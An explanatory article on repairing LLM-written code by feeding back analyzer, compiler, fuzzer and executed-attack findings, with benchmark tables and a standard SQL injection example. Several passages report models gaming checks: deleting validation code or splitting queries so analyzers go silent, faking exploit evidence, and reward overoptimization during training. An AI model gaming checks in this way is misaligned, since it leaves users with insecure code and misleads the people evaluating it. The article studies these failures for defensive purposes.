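# Feeding static analysis and fuzzing findings back to language models to repair code

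## How the feedback loop works

In a feedback loop, a large language model revises code using reports from a tool that looks for faults. The tool examines the code, a script copies its report into a prompt, the model returns a new version, and the tool runs again on that version. The cycle ends when the tool has nothing left to report or when it reaches its limit on attempts. Security is a common reason to use such a loop, since working code can still be vulnerable to attack. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found that frontier coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, a benchmark drawn from real software repositories.

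### What the tools report

A static analyzer looks for faults in source code without running it. It applies a set of rules and, when a line matches one, raises an alert that names the rule and the line. Analyzers differ in how much of the program a rule takes into account. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs security checks over it, and that Semgrep matches code against patterns that follow the syntax of the language. CodeQL stores the program in a database and follows data from one function to the next.

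One analyzer can therefore flag code that another does not. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a thread on CodeQL's GitHub issue tracker, a user reported that Bandit flagged a function that built a database query out of strings, while CodeQL did not. A maintainer replied that CodeQL reports a vulnerability only when user-controlled data flows into such a string and the string reaches a place where the program executes it. CodeQL also had no model of Pandas, the data library involved, so it could have missed a real attack path.

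A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to make it crash or misbehave. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) describes how feedback-driven fuzzers refine their inputs step by step, using signals such as crashes and coverage (which parts of the program an input reached). Some faults don't cause a crash by themselves. For example, a program may write one byte past the end of a buffer and keep running. Developers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it and print a report when it makes an error such as an invalid memory access. The fuzzer saves the crashing input, and anyone can reproduce the crash by running the program on that input again. Here, "finding" means either an analyzer's alert or a fuzzer's crash.

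Tools sometimes raise false alarms on safe code and miss real weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-89*, a reference entry on SQL injection, gives typical causes of both. An analyzer may raise a false alarm because it doesn't recognize that the program already validates its input, and it may miss a weakness because it doesn't know that a library function sends commands to the database.

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and recall is the share of insecure programs that the tool flags. Lunghi and colleagues computed both for Bandit and Semgrep on working Python programs written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests, recall was 4.2%, so even a loop that perfectly repaired every flagged program would have left nearly all the insecure ones unchanged. Recall reached 93.8% on RiskyPy, but that benchmark includes only tasks on which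 one of the two analyzers had flagged a model's solution. Precision there was 47.6%, while a language model acting as judge rated 45.5% of all the working programs insecure, so a flagged program was only slightly more likely to be insecure than the average working program.

Most security alerts carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list that the non-profit MITRE publishes. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* contains 944 types of weakness. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a specific vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE number (OpenSSF, *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*). SQL injection, the weakness in the example below, is CWE-89 and ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*.

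### The loop in pseudocode

```
code   <- model(task)          # or take existing code
rounds <- 0
repeat:
    findings <- tool(code)
    if findings is empty:  return code   # the tool is silent
    if rounds = budget:    return code   # findings remain
    prompt    <- code + findings + request to change the code
    candidate <- model(prompt)
    rounds    <- rounds + 1
    if candidate passes the gate:  code <- candidate
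```

Each pass through the loop is called a round. The model receives a revision prompt containing its code, the finding and a request to fix it, and returns a candidate fix. The candidate fix replaces the old code only if it passes a set of automatic checks, called the gate. If it fails, the next round starts from the old code.

Real systems implement these steps differently. Kadam's version runs three Python tools, passes the model at most three findings per round with security findings first, and keeps a revision only if the public tests pass and the number of findings falls. In feedback-driven security patching, an early system, the model first turns Bandit's report into several candidate fixes. Lunghi and colleagues allowed each method they compared five rounds. If the tool is a fuzzer, the line that calls it also needs a time limit, because a fuzzer can always try another input.

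The pseudocode returns a program both when the tool reports no more findings and when the budget runs out. A loop should also return the last findings so that the caller can tell which happened.

### An SQL query, from alert to fix

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. This Python function looks up a student by name:

```python
def find_student(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
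    return cursor.fetchall()
```

It works for "Alice". The trouble is that whatever the user types becomes part of the command. Jia, Gerlach and Aasland (2022), in *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example*, put a short attack of this kind into Python's own documentation. If the user types `' OR TRUE; --`, the database receives

```sql
SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The first character closes the quotation, `OR TRUE` makes the condition true for every row, and the two hyphens comment out the leftover quotation mark, so the function returns the whole table.

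The first scan raises one alert. Bandit has a rule, Bandit's *B608*, for strings that resemble SQL and take part in some string-building operation:

```
B608: Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction.
Severity: Medium   Confidence: Medium   CWE-89   Line 2
```

Confidence is medium because the string sits directly inside a call to `execute`. Had the programmer stored it in a variable first, the same rule would have reported low confidence. The loop now builds a revision prompt, which might read:

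```
Here is a Python function: [the three lines above]
Bandit raised this alert on line 2: B608, possible SQL injection vector
through string-based query construction (CWE-89).
Rewrite the function to remove the weakness. Keep its name, its parameters
and its return value. Reply with the complete function.
```

A capable model answers with a parameterized query:

```python
def find_student(cursor, name):
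    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The text of the command no longer changes. The question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the name separately, as a value. It therefore treats the attacker's string as a name, which matches no student. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a similar pair of programs with their output. In the unsafe program, a malicious "name" deletes the table of students, while in the safe one the database stores it as ordinary text.

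Bandit runs again and raises no alert, so the function is now analyzer-clean. That establishes that no line matches any rule in this scan. A reader can check in a moment that this particular fix is sound, but the loop has only the silence to go on, and much worse candidates would have produced the same silence. Suppose the model had split the query over two lines:

```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = "
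    query += f"'{name}'"
```

Code can pass Bandit's SQL injection check, B608, without being correctly repaired. OpenSSF notes that Bandit detects a full SQL string assigned to a variable but not the same query assembled over several lines, so splitting the query can remove the warning and leave the injection in place. B608 also misses a placeholder with quotation marks around it, because the code contains no string-building to match. According to CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, most database libraries add their own quotation marks, so the extra pair makes injection possible again. A function that returns an empty list without querying the database would also pass.

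Even with the good fix, a clean Bandit scan is no evidence that the lookup still works, because Bandit does not run the function. The placeholder might not match the database library, for instance. The question mark suits Python's sqlite3 library, while CodeQL's example for the web framework Django uses `%s`. The scan also doesn't establish whether the person asking is allowed to see the student's record. MITRE gives the example of a program that displays messages by number. One small change removes the injection, but if the program holds messages for several users, it may also need to check that the user is allowed to read the requested message. Missing authorization ranks fourth in the 2025 Top 25. Finding out whether the loop made the code secure requires an independent test of security or correctness that the loop neither sees nor optimizes.

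### Counterexamples and self-repair

Program synthesis, which derives programs automatically from specifications, used a stricter form of this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), long before language models wrote code. *Decomposition-Based Synthesis for Applying Divide-and-Conquer-Like Algorithmic Paradigms* (2022) credits the method to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who published it in 2006. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) traces its origin to "sketches", partial programs whose gaps the computer fills in.

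*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) states the problem as a formula. The task is to find values *e* (the missing parts of the program) such that *F*(*e*, *u*) holds for every input *u*, where *F* expresses the specification. The method keeps a set *D* of inputs:

1. The synthesizer proposes an *e* for which *F*(*e*, *u*) holds for every *u* in *D*.
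2. The verifier searches all possible inputs for a *u* that makes *F*(*e*, *u*) false.
3. If no such *u* exists, *e* is a solution and the search ends.
4. Otherwise that *u*, the counterexample, joins *D*, and the synthesizer tries again.

If the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, the first proposal might be "return x". The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, y = 2, which eliminates that program and every other program that returns 1 for this pair. The second proposal, "return y", is correct for that pair, but the verifier finds that it fails for x = 2, y = 1. The third proposal compares the two numbers, and no counterexample exists. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains that the verifier is typically a SAT or SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. If the solver finds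 that no assignment violates the specification, this proves that the proposed program meets it.

In 2023, work on language models used tests in place of the verifier. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) studied a loop in which a model writes a program and unit tests check it on inputs with known answers. If the program fails, a feedback model receives it with the error message and explains what went wrong, and a repair model uses the explanation to write a new version. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) also fed test results back to the model. The analyzer loop keeps this design but uses an analyzer's findings instead of test failures.

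Replacing the solver in CEGIS with an analyzer removes the final proof and two other guarantees. A solver's counterexample is always a real failure, but an analyzer's alert may be false, in which case the loop prompts the model to change correct code. CEGIS also ensures by construction that every new candidate satisfies all earlier counterexamples. A language model has access to earlier findings only if the prompt still includes them, and even then it may reintroduce an old fault in a later round.

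A model can also make a program less secure by deleting code. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, describe revisions in which a model removes a function that validates input. This makes the program easier to attack, but static analyzers look for known bad patterns and report nothing if the remaining code matches none of them. Their system keeps the CEGIS loop but replaces the solver with static analysis plus checks that security-critical code is still present, and it reports failures to the model in ordinary language. They accept losing formal completeness because many security properties are hard to write as formulas.

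A crashing input found by a fuzzer is a true counterexample because it shows a real failure, and the loop can rerun it on every later version. A run without crashes is only weak evidence that the program is correct, since it covers only the inputs that the fuzzer tried. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that attacks a program with generated scripts and examines the record of each run. When an attack succeeds, the model receives the script, the record of the run and the reason it counts as a violation. For the same reason that a crash-free run is weak evidence, FALCON returns "no evidence" when no attack yields usable evidence, and does not count the program as secure.

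### Self-critique without a tool

A model can also review its own code without a tool. Lunghi and colleagues call this internal feedback, as opposed to external feedback from an independent program. In Self-Refine, the standard method, one model writes the code, criticizes it, and revises it until it finds no more issues. A mistaken belief that led the model to introduce a fault can also lead it to approve the fault on review.

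Feedback from running code is not necessarily external. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), the model writes both the program and its tests, including the expected outputs, so running the tests checks the program against the model's own standard of correctness.

Le and colleagues compared these sources of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini repaired its solutions to the 119 security-critical tasks in the CWEval benchmark over five rounds, while the benchmark's tests stayed hidden. For each source, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of programs that the source counted as secure and in the share that passed the hidden tests of function and security.

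| Source of feedback | By its own verdict | On the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests with model-written expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

The model judge approved more and more programs that were no better. Le and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that a model judging source code must reason about many possible runs, while a model judging the record of a run needs to consider only that one. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 88% of such records and 61% of source programs.

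Kadam also found that the tool worked better. With four calls to each of four models, the analyzer loop produced programs that were both correct and secure on CWEval 6 to 8 percentage points more often than Self-Refine did. This may be partly because an analyzer uses no model calls, so four calls allow a first draft and up to three revisions, whereas each round of Self-Refine needs one call for the critique and another for the revision.

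Self-critique sometimes works nearly as well as analyzer feedback. On RiskyPy, Self-Refine raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 63.5%, while the best analyzer-based method that Lunghi and colleagues tried reached 66.2%. Most of that improvement evidently came from asking a strong model to review its own code. With the weaker Qwen2.5-72B, the same self-critique lowered the share from 34.7% to 25.6%.

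## Choosing the tool that supplies the feedback

A repair loop can fix only the faults that its feedback tool reports. Tools differ in which faults they detect, what they need to run, and how they go wrong.

| Source of feedback | Detects | Needs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Violations of the language's rules | Source code and its libraries | Silent on code that compiles but does the wrong thing |
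| Pattern-matching analyzer (Bandit, Semgrep) | Lines that resemble known mistakes | Source code only | Flags harmless lookalikes and misses unusual forms of a mistake |
| Data-flow analyzer (CodeQL) | Paths from user input to a dangerous operation | A database of the program and models of its libraries | Misses paths through libraries that it has no model of |
| Fuzzer | Crashes and, with sanitizers, memory errors | A program that runs, and computing time | Misses faults that cause no crash and inputs that it never generates |
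| Model-written attacks, executed | Harmful behavior in an actual run | A program that runs, a sandbox and model calls | Misses attacks that the model never writes, and some attacks are fake |
| Model that reads the code | In principle, any weakness | Model calls only | Flags secure code and approves insecure code |

### Compilers

A compiler error is never a false alarm, since the program will not build until someone fixes it. Compiler errors are more helpful in some languages than in others. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which parts of a program may use or change a value, which prevents many of the memory errors that make C programs vulnerable.

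Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, had seven recent models translate C libraries into Rust and write small tools that used recently changed library functions. Without feedback, 65.9% of the outputs failed to compile. Returning the compiler's messages to the model, for up to 15 or 20 rounds, cut this to 20.7%. More programs also worked. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the unit tests on 61.0% of the translations, up from 32.0%. Only 7.5% of its translations still failed to compile, so about three in ten compiled but failed the tests, and the compiler could provide no further feedback for fixing them.

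A tool's message adds little when the mistake is obvious from the code. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 50 Java programs that did not compile, nearly all because of syntax errors. It repaired 47 with the compiler's output and 46 when told only that the code was wrong. On faulty Python programs, GPT-4o repaired 54.1% with reports from the static analyzer Pylint, 57.5% when told only that the code was wrong, and 60.4% with the output of failing tests. These are older models and ordinary bugs, but the Pylint result suggests that a report about something other than the actual fault can distract a model. The kind of fault also matters, since Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found that models fix syntax and runtime errors far more easily than logic errors.

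### Static analyzers

Analyzers take little compute, produce the same results on every run and can examine code that no test reaches. Choosing between a pattern matcher and a data-flow analyzer partly means trading false alarms against missed weaknesses. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human labels on 1,080 programs generated by GPT-4o. According to the human labels, 39% of the programs contained the weakness that their task targeted.

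| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL found little that Semgrep had missed, so acting on an alert from either tool would have covered about 58% of the insecure programs, only slightly more than Semgrep alone. Requiring both tools to agree would have avoided many false alarms but missed 70% of the insecure programs. A repair loop that runs good functional tests before accepting an edit can better tolerate Semgrep's false alarms, because the tests will catch some of the needless edits that break the program.

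Recall can be far lower, as Lunghi and colleagues found on SecEvalPlus. Static rules miss weaknesses that depend on how the program runs, and an alert does not show that an attacker can exploit the code. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored programs with working exploits, on 145 tasks built from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. One exploit, a GIF image with a width of zero, broke code by GPT-5.4 that had passed every functional test. An exploit tests for only one weakness, however, so a program that resists it may still have others.

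### Fuzzers and security tests

Fuzzing takes a lot of computing time, and Wienczkowski notes that it fits poorly into the short time teams allow for automated checks on each change. It is most useful for C and C++, where memory errors are common and sanitizers can expose them. An SQL injection usually causes no crash, so a plain fuzzer would miss the faulty query in the student lookup.

A security test can check for such a fault directly if its expected result is right. Liang, Gan and colleagues used 31 Python tasks in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). For 22 of them, they confirmed that a secure program passed the tests and a deliberately vulnerable one failed. The models produced 465 first drafts and could revise each one up to twice. Using feedback from failing tests, they revised 80 unsuccessful drafts into programs that passed separate, hidden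 tests of function and security. No draft that had already passed the hidden tests got worse.

Even good tests miss some bugs. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one setting, all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drafts passed the visible tests, but five failed hidden tests. More rounds would not have helped, because the loop had no failure to send back to the model.

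### Four sources under the same conditions

Le and colleagues also broke down their five-round comparison on CWEval, with GPT-5.4-mini as the coding model, by programming language. The table shows the change in hidden-test results for each language alongside the overall changes, all in percentage points from the first round to the fifth.

| Source | Own verdict | Hidden tests | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
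|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed attacks (FALCON) | +33.3 | +25.2 | +25.8 | +19.0 | +26.3 | +26.1 | +28.0 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 | 0 | +4.8 | +10.5 | +8.7 | +12.0 |
| Model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 | 0 | −19.0 | −10.5 | 0 | +24.0 |
| Tests with model-written expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 | +9.7 | +4.8 | −15.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |

With FALCON, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests of function and security rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, or 30 more programs out of 119. With CodeQL, eight more passed. Each language had only 19 to 31 tasks, so one program changes a language's pass rate by three to five percentage points. Still, the average change with the model judge was zero only because a large gain in Python offset a large loss in C++. The gain in Python may help explain why self-critique did nearly as well as analyzer feedback on RiskyPy, which contains only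 Python tasks.

The gain from CodeQL's feedback was small, largely because the tool detected so few vulnerabilities. In a separate measurement on CWEval programs, it flagged 34% of the insecure programs and 18% of the secure ones.

The model-written tests did worst, although they too ran the program. To write such a test, a model must decide in advance what a secure program would return. Suppose a test attacks a function that reads files, and passes only if the function returns an empty string. A secure function that raises an error instead would fail the test, and the loop would prompt the model to change correct code. Liang and colleagues had checked most of their tests against known secure and vulnerable programs, which may be why their feedback helped.

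### How FALCON works

FALCON avoids the problem by never stating an expected result. A model in the role of attacker writes probes, short scripts that run the program on hostile input and record what happens. For a function that should read files only from an upload folder, a probe might contain these lines:

```python
# The probe has placed secret.txt outside the upload folder.
# The file contains the marker CANARY-17.
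result = read_upload("../secret.txt")
print("OBSERVATION:", result)
```

If the marker appears in the output, the function has read a file it should not be able to reach. A secure function may raise an error, return nothing or return a warning, and the probe can be written without knowing which.

A probe can also fake a violation, for example by opening `secret.txt` itself and printing the marker, or by replacing `read_upload` with its own version. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of model-written exploits for 20 known Java vulnerabilities, found that models often produced exploits that looked valid when run but were not. Common errors included hard-coded results and simulated vulnerabilities. To catch such fakes, FALCON rejects a script that redefines its target or performs the forbidden operation itself. After the run, it checks the record of function calls to confirm that the target produced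 the effect. On SusVibes, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, most of them only after the run.

FALCON evaluates the remaining runs in three stages. It first checks for a crash from a memory error or a sanitizer. It then applies 21 hand-written detectors, each looking for the visible sign of a weakness, such as a secret marker in the output or hostile text inside a database query. A model judges only the runs that these checks leave undecided.

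FALCON can find only the faults that its probes trigger. When GPT-5.4 attacked code it had written itself, it exposed a violation on 20% of CWEval tasks with one probe per task and on 40% with 10 to 20 probes. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 17% however many probes Le and colleagues requested. A "secure" verdict therefore means only that no accepted probe exposed a violation. FALCON also needs code that runs in a sandbox with its libraries installed, whereas a static analyzer can scan a project that doesn't build.

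### Why one run is easier to judge than source code

A judge must check for absolute paths, encoded characters and links to other folders before approving `read_upload` from its source, but it can judge a single run just by looking for the secret marker. Accuracy was higher on runs than on source code for GPT-5.2 (88% versus 61%), GPT-5-mini (78% versus 60%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (83% versus 67%).

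When GPT-5.2 judged source code, it wrongly flagged half of the secure cases and missed 28% of the insecure ones. When it judged runs, it missed almost no insecure cases but still flagged 24% of the secure ones. Judging source code also cost about twice as much, because the model wrote longer answers.

FALCON's hand-written checks did better than any of these judges. The crash check alone recognized 68% of the insecure cases, and together with the 21 detectors it reached 97.5% accuracy without calling a model. Adding the model judge for undecided runs raised accuracy to between 98.2% and 98.7%. These figures overstate how well FALCON works as a whole, because the attacks came from CWEval's own tests, and finding the right attack is often harder than interpreting the resulting run.

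### Smaller gains inside coding agents

FALCON also added 22.5 to 24.0 points for three versions of GPT-5.4 on SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark of 98 tasks. The gains were much smaller when coding agents edited whole repositories. On the 186 tasks of SusVibes, Le and colleagues had FALCON attack each patch before it was accepted and return any violation to the agent, up to five times. They tested four models in the agent programs SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code.

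Averaged over the three programs, the share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points. GPT-5.4's share, for example, rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. The share that passed the functional tests also rose slightly, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. With FALCON, about three quarters or more of the tasks still failed the security tests.

The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference. The reference solutions average 172 lines on SusVibes and 10 on CWEval, and they may span several files, so a handful of probes is more likely to miss a fault in the larger changes. Part of the gain may also come from the extra attempts, since the agents without FALCON had no such repair rounds. Le and colleagues did not run CodeQL or a model judge in the same agents, so the ranking from CWEval may not hold for repositories.

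### FALCON as a training reward

A source of feedback can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Le and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, with a score based half on unit tests and half on a security signal. They compared FALCON with REAL, which uses a static analyzer, and SecCodePRM, a model trained to rate the security of code. The table shows the percentage of hidden tasks on which the trained models wrote working and secure programs.

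| Security signal | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and one of the other two | 52.0 to 57.3 | 70.9 to 77.3 |

Every model's training score rose steadily, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's hidden results eventually fell. Le and colleagues interpret this as reward overoptimization, in which the model gets better at raising its score and worse at the task the score is meant to measure. Combining REAL and SecCodePRM did not help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

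For training, Le and colleagues left out the model judge and penalized a program only when a crash or a detector provided evidence of a violation. Programs with no such evidence against them received the full security score. They accepted missed faults because repeated false alarms would teach the model to write overcautious code that does less of what the task requires. To save time, they also reused one fixed set of probes, so a model could learn to resist those particular attacks.

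### Combining static and dynamic tools

Analyzers and executed tests miss different faults, so several systems use both. *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, built on GPT-4o. Its "static analyzer" is itself a language model, instructed to look for CWE weaknesses. After up to four rounds of this review, a fuzzer runs the program on mutated inputs and reports any crash to the coding model.

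On 121 Python tasks, Bandit flagged 44 of AutoSafeCoder's programs, compared with 59 from GPT-4o alone. Bandit took no part in the loop, but the absence of a Bandit warning is still weaker evidence than a security test. On HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 programming problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 90.9% to 87.8%, a loss of five problems. The fuzzer contributed little. It processed only 65 of the 121 programs, partly because of incompatible dependencies, and found five that crashed, all of which the loop fixed.

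Later systems add symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that lead to an error. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026) combines it with compiler messages, CodeQL and examples of earlier repairs. The rate of critical security defects in code by CodeLlama-7B fell from 58.6% to 22.2%. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) describes a similar system that reduced the same model's security defects from 49% to 19% on 5,000 C tasks. It does not test which component was responsible, leaving that to later work. Both systems used small, old models, and a lower defect rate does not show that the programs still did what the task required.

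Mixing sources of feedback can help with ordinary bugs. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 63.6% of faulty programs with mixed feedback and 57.9% with test failures alone. But one tool's finding can also mislead another. When Le and colleagues told FALCON's attacker which weakness to look for, a correct hint made almost no difference, while a wrong one cut the share of tasks with a successful attack from 26.9% to 16.8%. Findings from an analyzer that often raises false alarms could therefore mislead the attacker.

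Systems that optimize for security can also produce fewer working programs, as AutoSafeCoder did. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that several methods broke working programs, sometimes by deleting the vulnerable code. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs from PromSec, an analyzer-guided method, as secure, but only 15.5% passed the functional tests and were rated secure by every analyzer.

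The same trade-off appears without any analyzer. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for 48 tasks and could run them. Asking it for secure as well as working code raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose by only 1.2 points, to 87.9%.

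## Selecting which alerts to pass to the model

Every alert that a loop forwards prompts the model to edit the program, and any edit can break it. If the program was already secure, the edit brings no benefit. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that forwards every alert. Two small models wrote programs for 101 Python tasks and had to repair any program in which Bandit reported a fault. The table shows the share of programs in each group before and after repair.

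| Model | Works | No Bandit alert | Works and no Bandit alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4% → 29.7% | 9.9% → 52.5% | 3.0% → 17.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 72.3% → 37.6% | 5.0% → 59.4% | 2.0% → 25.7% |

The share of working programs fell by about half. The results in the last column improved, but Bandit both guided those repairs and scored them. In a larger experiment, Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring security independently of the analyzers that supplied the alerts.

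### The experiment

Lunghi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs for three Python benchmarks. They chose these benchmarks because alerts match the real security problems to a different degree in each.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Security score | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | Exploits against the running server | The most frequent one contradicts the specification |
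| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model as judge | Common, because of how the tasks were chosen |

The RiskyPy score is the least certain of the three. Two software engineers labeled the same 50 programs as secure or not and agreed on only 66% of them, mainly because one was stricter. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another engineer, but small differences in scores on this benchmark mean little.

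The main measure was the share of tasks for which a method produced a working, secure program. The comparison included Self-Refine, feedback-driven security patching, PromSec and a baseline without feedback. PromSec never shows the model the alerts and uses Bandit only to score each version and determine when to stop. Lunghi and colleagues added two methods of their own, Comment and Steering, which give the model an alert while it is still writing the program.

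### Precision and recall: a worked case

Recall (the share of insecure programs that the tool flags) limits what any selection of alerts can achieve. Precision (the share of flagged programs that are insecure) determines how often the loop prompts the model to change code that is already secure.

Take 100 working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on SecEvalPlus, with the rates that Lunghi and colleagues measured:

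- 62 of the programs are insecure.
- The analyzers flag 3.5 of the 100.
- Precision is 75%, so 0.75 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6 of the flagged programs are insecure.
- Recall is 2.6 / 62 ≈ 4.2%.
- If the model repairs every flagged program perfectly, 62 − 2.6 ≈ 59 insecure programs remain.

The precision is less impressive than it looks because 62% of all the working programs were insecure, so choosing programs at random would have been right 62% of the time. It was also calculated from only about a dozen flagged programs. On BaxBench, the alerts did no better than chance for this model. Exploits succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged working applications and 41.0% of all working applications. On RiskyPy, the judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs secure, depending on the model.

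### Comment and Steering

Most repair loops wait for a complete program, but Comment and Steering run Semgrep each time the model finishes a line, as long as the unfinished code is syntactically valid. When Semgrep raises an alert, a script stops the model, deletes the flagged code and adds the alert to the model's input. The model then continues from that point.

In Comment, the model is instructed to introduce each block of code with a comment, such as "We will now read the file". After an alert, the script deletes everything back to the last such comment before the flagged line. It then inserts a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and contains Semgrep's message.

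Steering puts the alert in the user's message instead. The script deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the rule's name, its CWE number, Semgrep's message and a recommended fix to the message. GPT-5.2 wrote the recommendations, one per rule, before the experiment. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert appears again, the model starts the program over, because the cause may be an early decision, such as importing a package, which the model then tends to use. Steering allows up to five rollbacks per program.

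Both methods regenerate only part of the program after most alerts, so they use few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They produced 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as the baseline, while feedback-driven security patching produced up to 9.8 times as many, Self-Refine up to 18.3 times and PromSec up to 24.1 times. The advantage can disappear in running time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a fast model, Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as the baseline, because the script had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the request after every rollback.

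### Results by model and benchmark

The table shows the percentage of tasks for which DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a working and secure program. The last column gives output tokens on RiskyPy as a multiple of the baseline.

| Method | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.4 | 38.9 | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 31.2 | 37.7 | 63.5 | 18.3 |
| Feedback-driven security patching | 31.2 | 2.4 | 66.2 | 9.8 |
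| PromSec | 29.3 | 38.1 | 44.7 | 24.1 |
| Comment | 34.3 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 1.9 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 28.6 | 64.4 | 1.7 |

The only statistically significant gains were those of Self-Refine, feedback-driven security patching and Steering on RiskyPy. Even these gains in security came with a drop in the number of working programs. With Steering, the share of programs that the judge rated secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, while the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

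Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering made more of their programs secure but broke so many that the share that both worked and were secure fell slightly. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained no more from the alerts than the 14-billion one. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is much larger than both, newer and from another developer, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made the alerts useful for it.

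### Which alerts lead to good repairs

Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened after each Semgrep rule interrupted Steering. They counted a case as solved if the baseline program worked but was insecure and the Steering program worked and was secure, and as broken if the baseline program worked and the Steering program did not. The table gives the percentage solved minus the percentage broken, with the number of cases in brackets.

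| What the rule flags | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | −6.1 (33) | +3.0 (99) | +28.3 (99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | −31.6 (19) | −33.3 (63) | +63.6 (33) |
| `pickle`, which loads stored objects | −50.0 (6) | −21.4 (14) | +41.7 (12) |
| Commands run through a shell | −27.8 (18) | −4.2 (48) | −2.2 (45) |
| Requests to addresses computed at run time | no cases | no cases | −4.1 (73) |
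| A server that listens on all network interfaces | −25.9 (27) | −15.9 (82) | −23.1 (78) |

The XML rule has a simple fix, since the defusedxml library offers a safer replacement for the standard parser. Often it is enough to change one import:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET      # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET     # replacement
```

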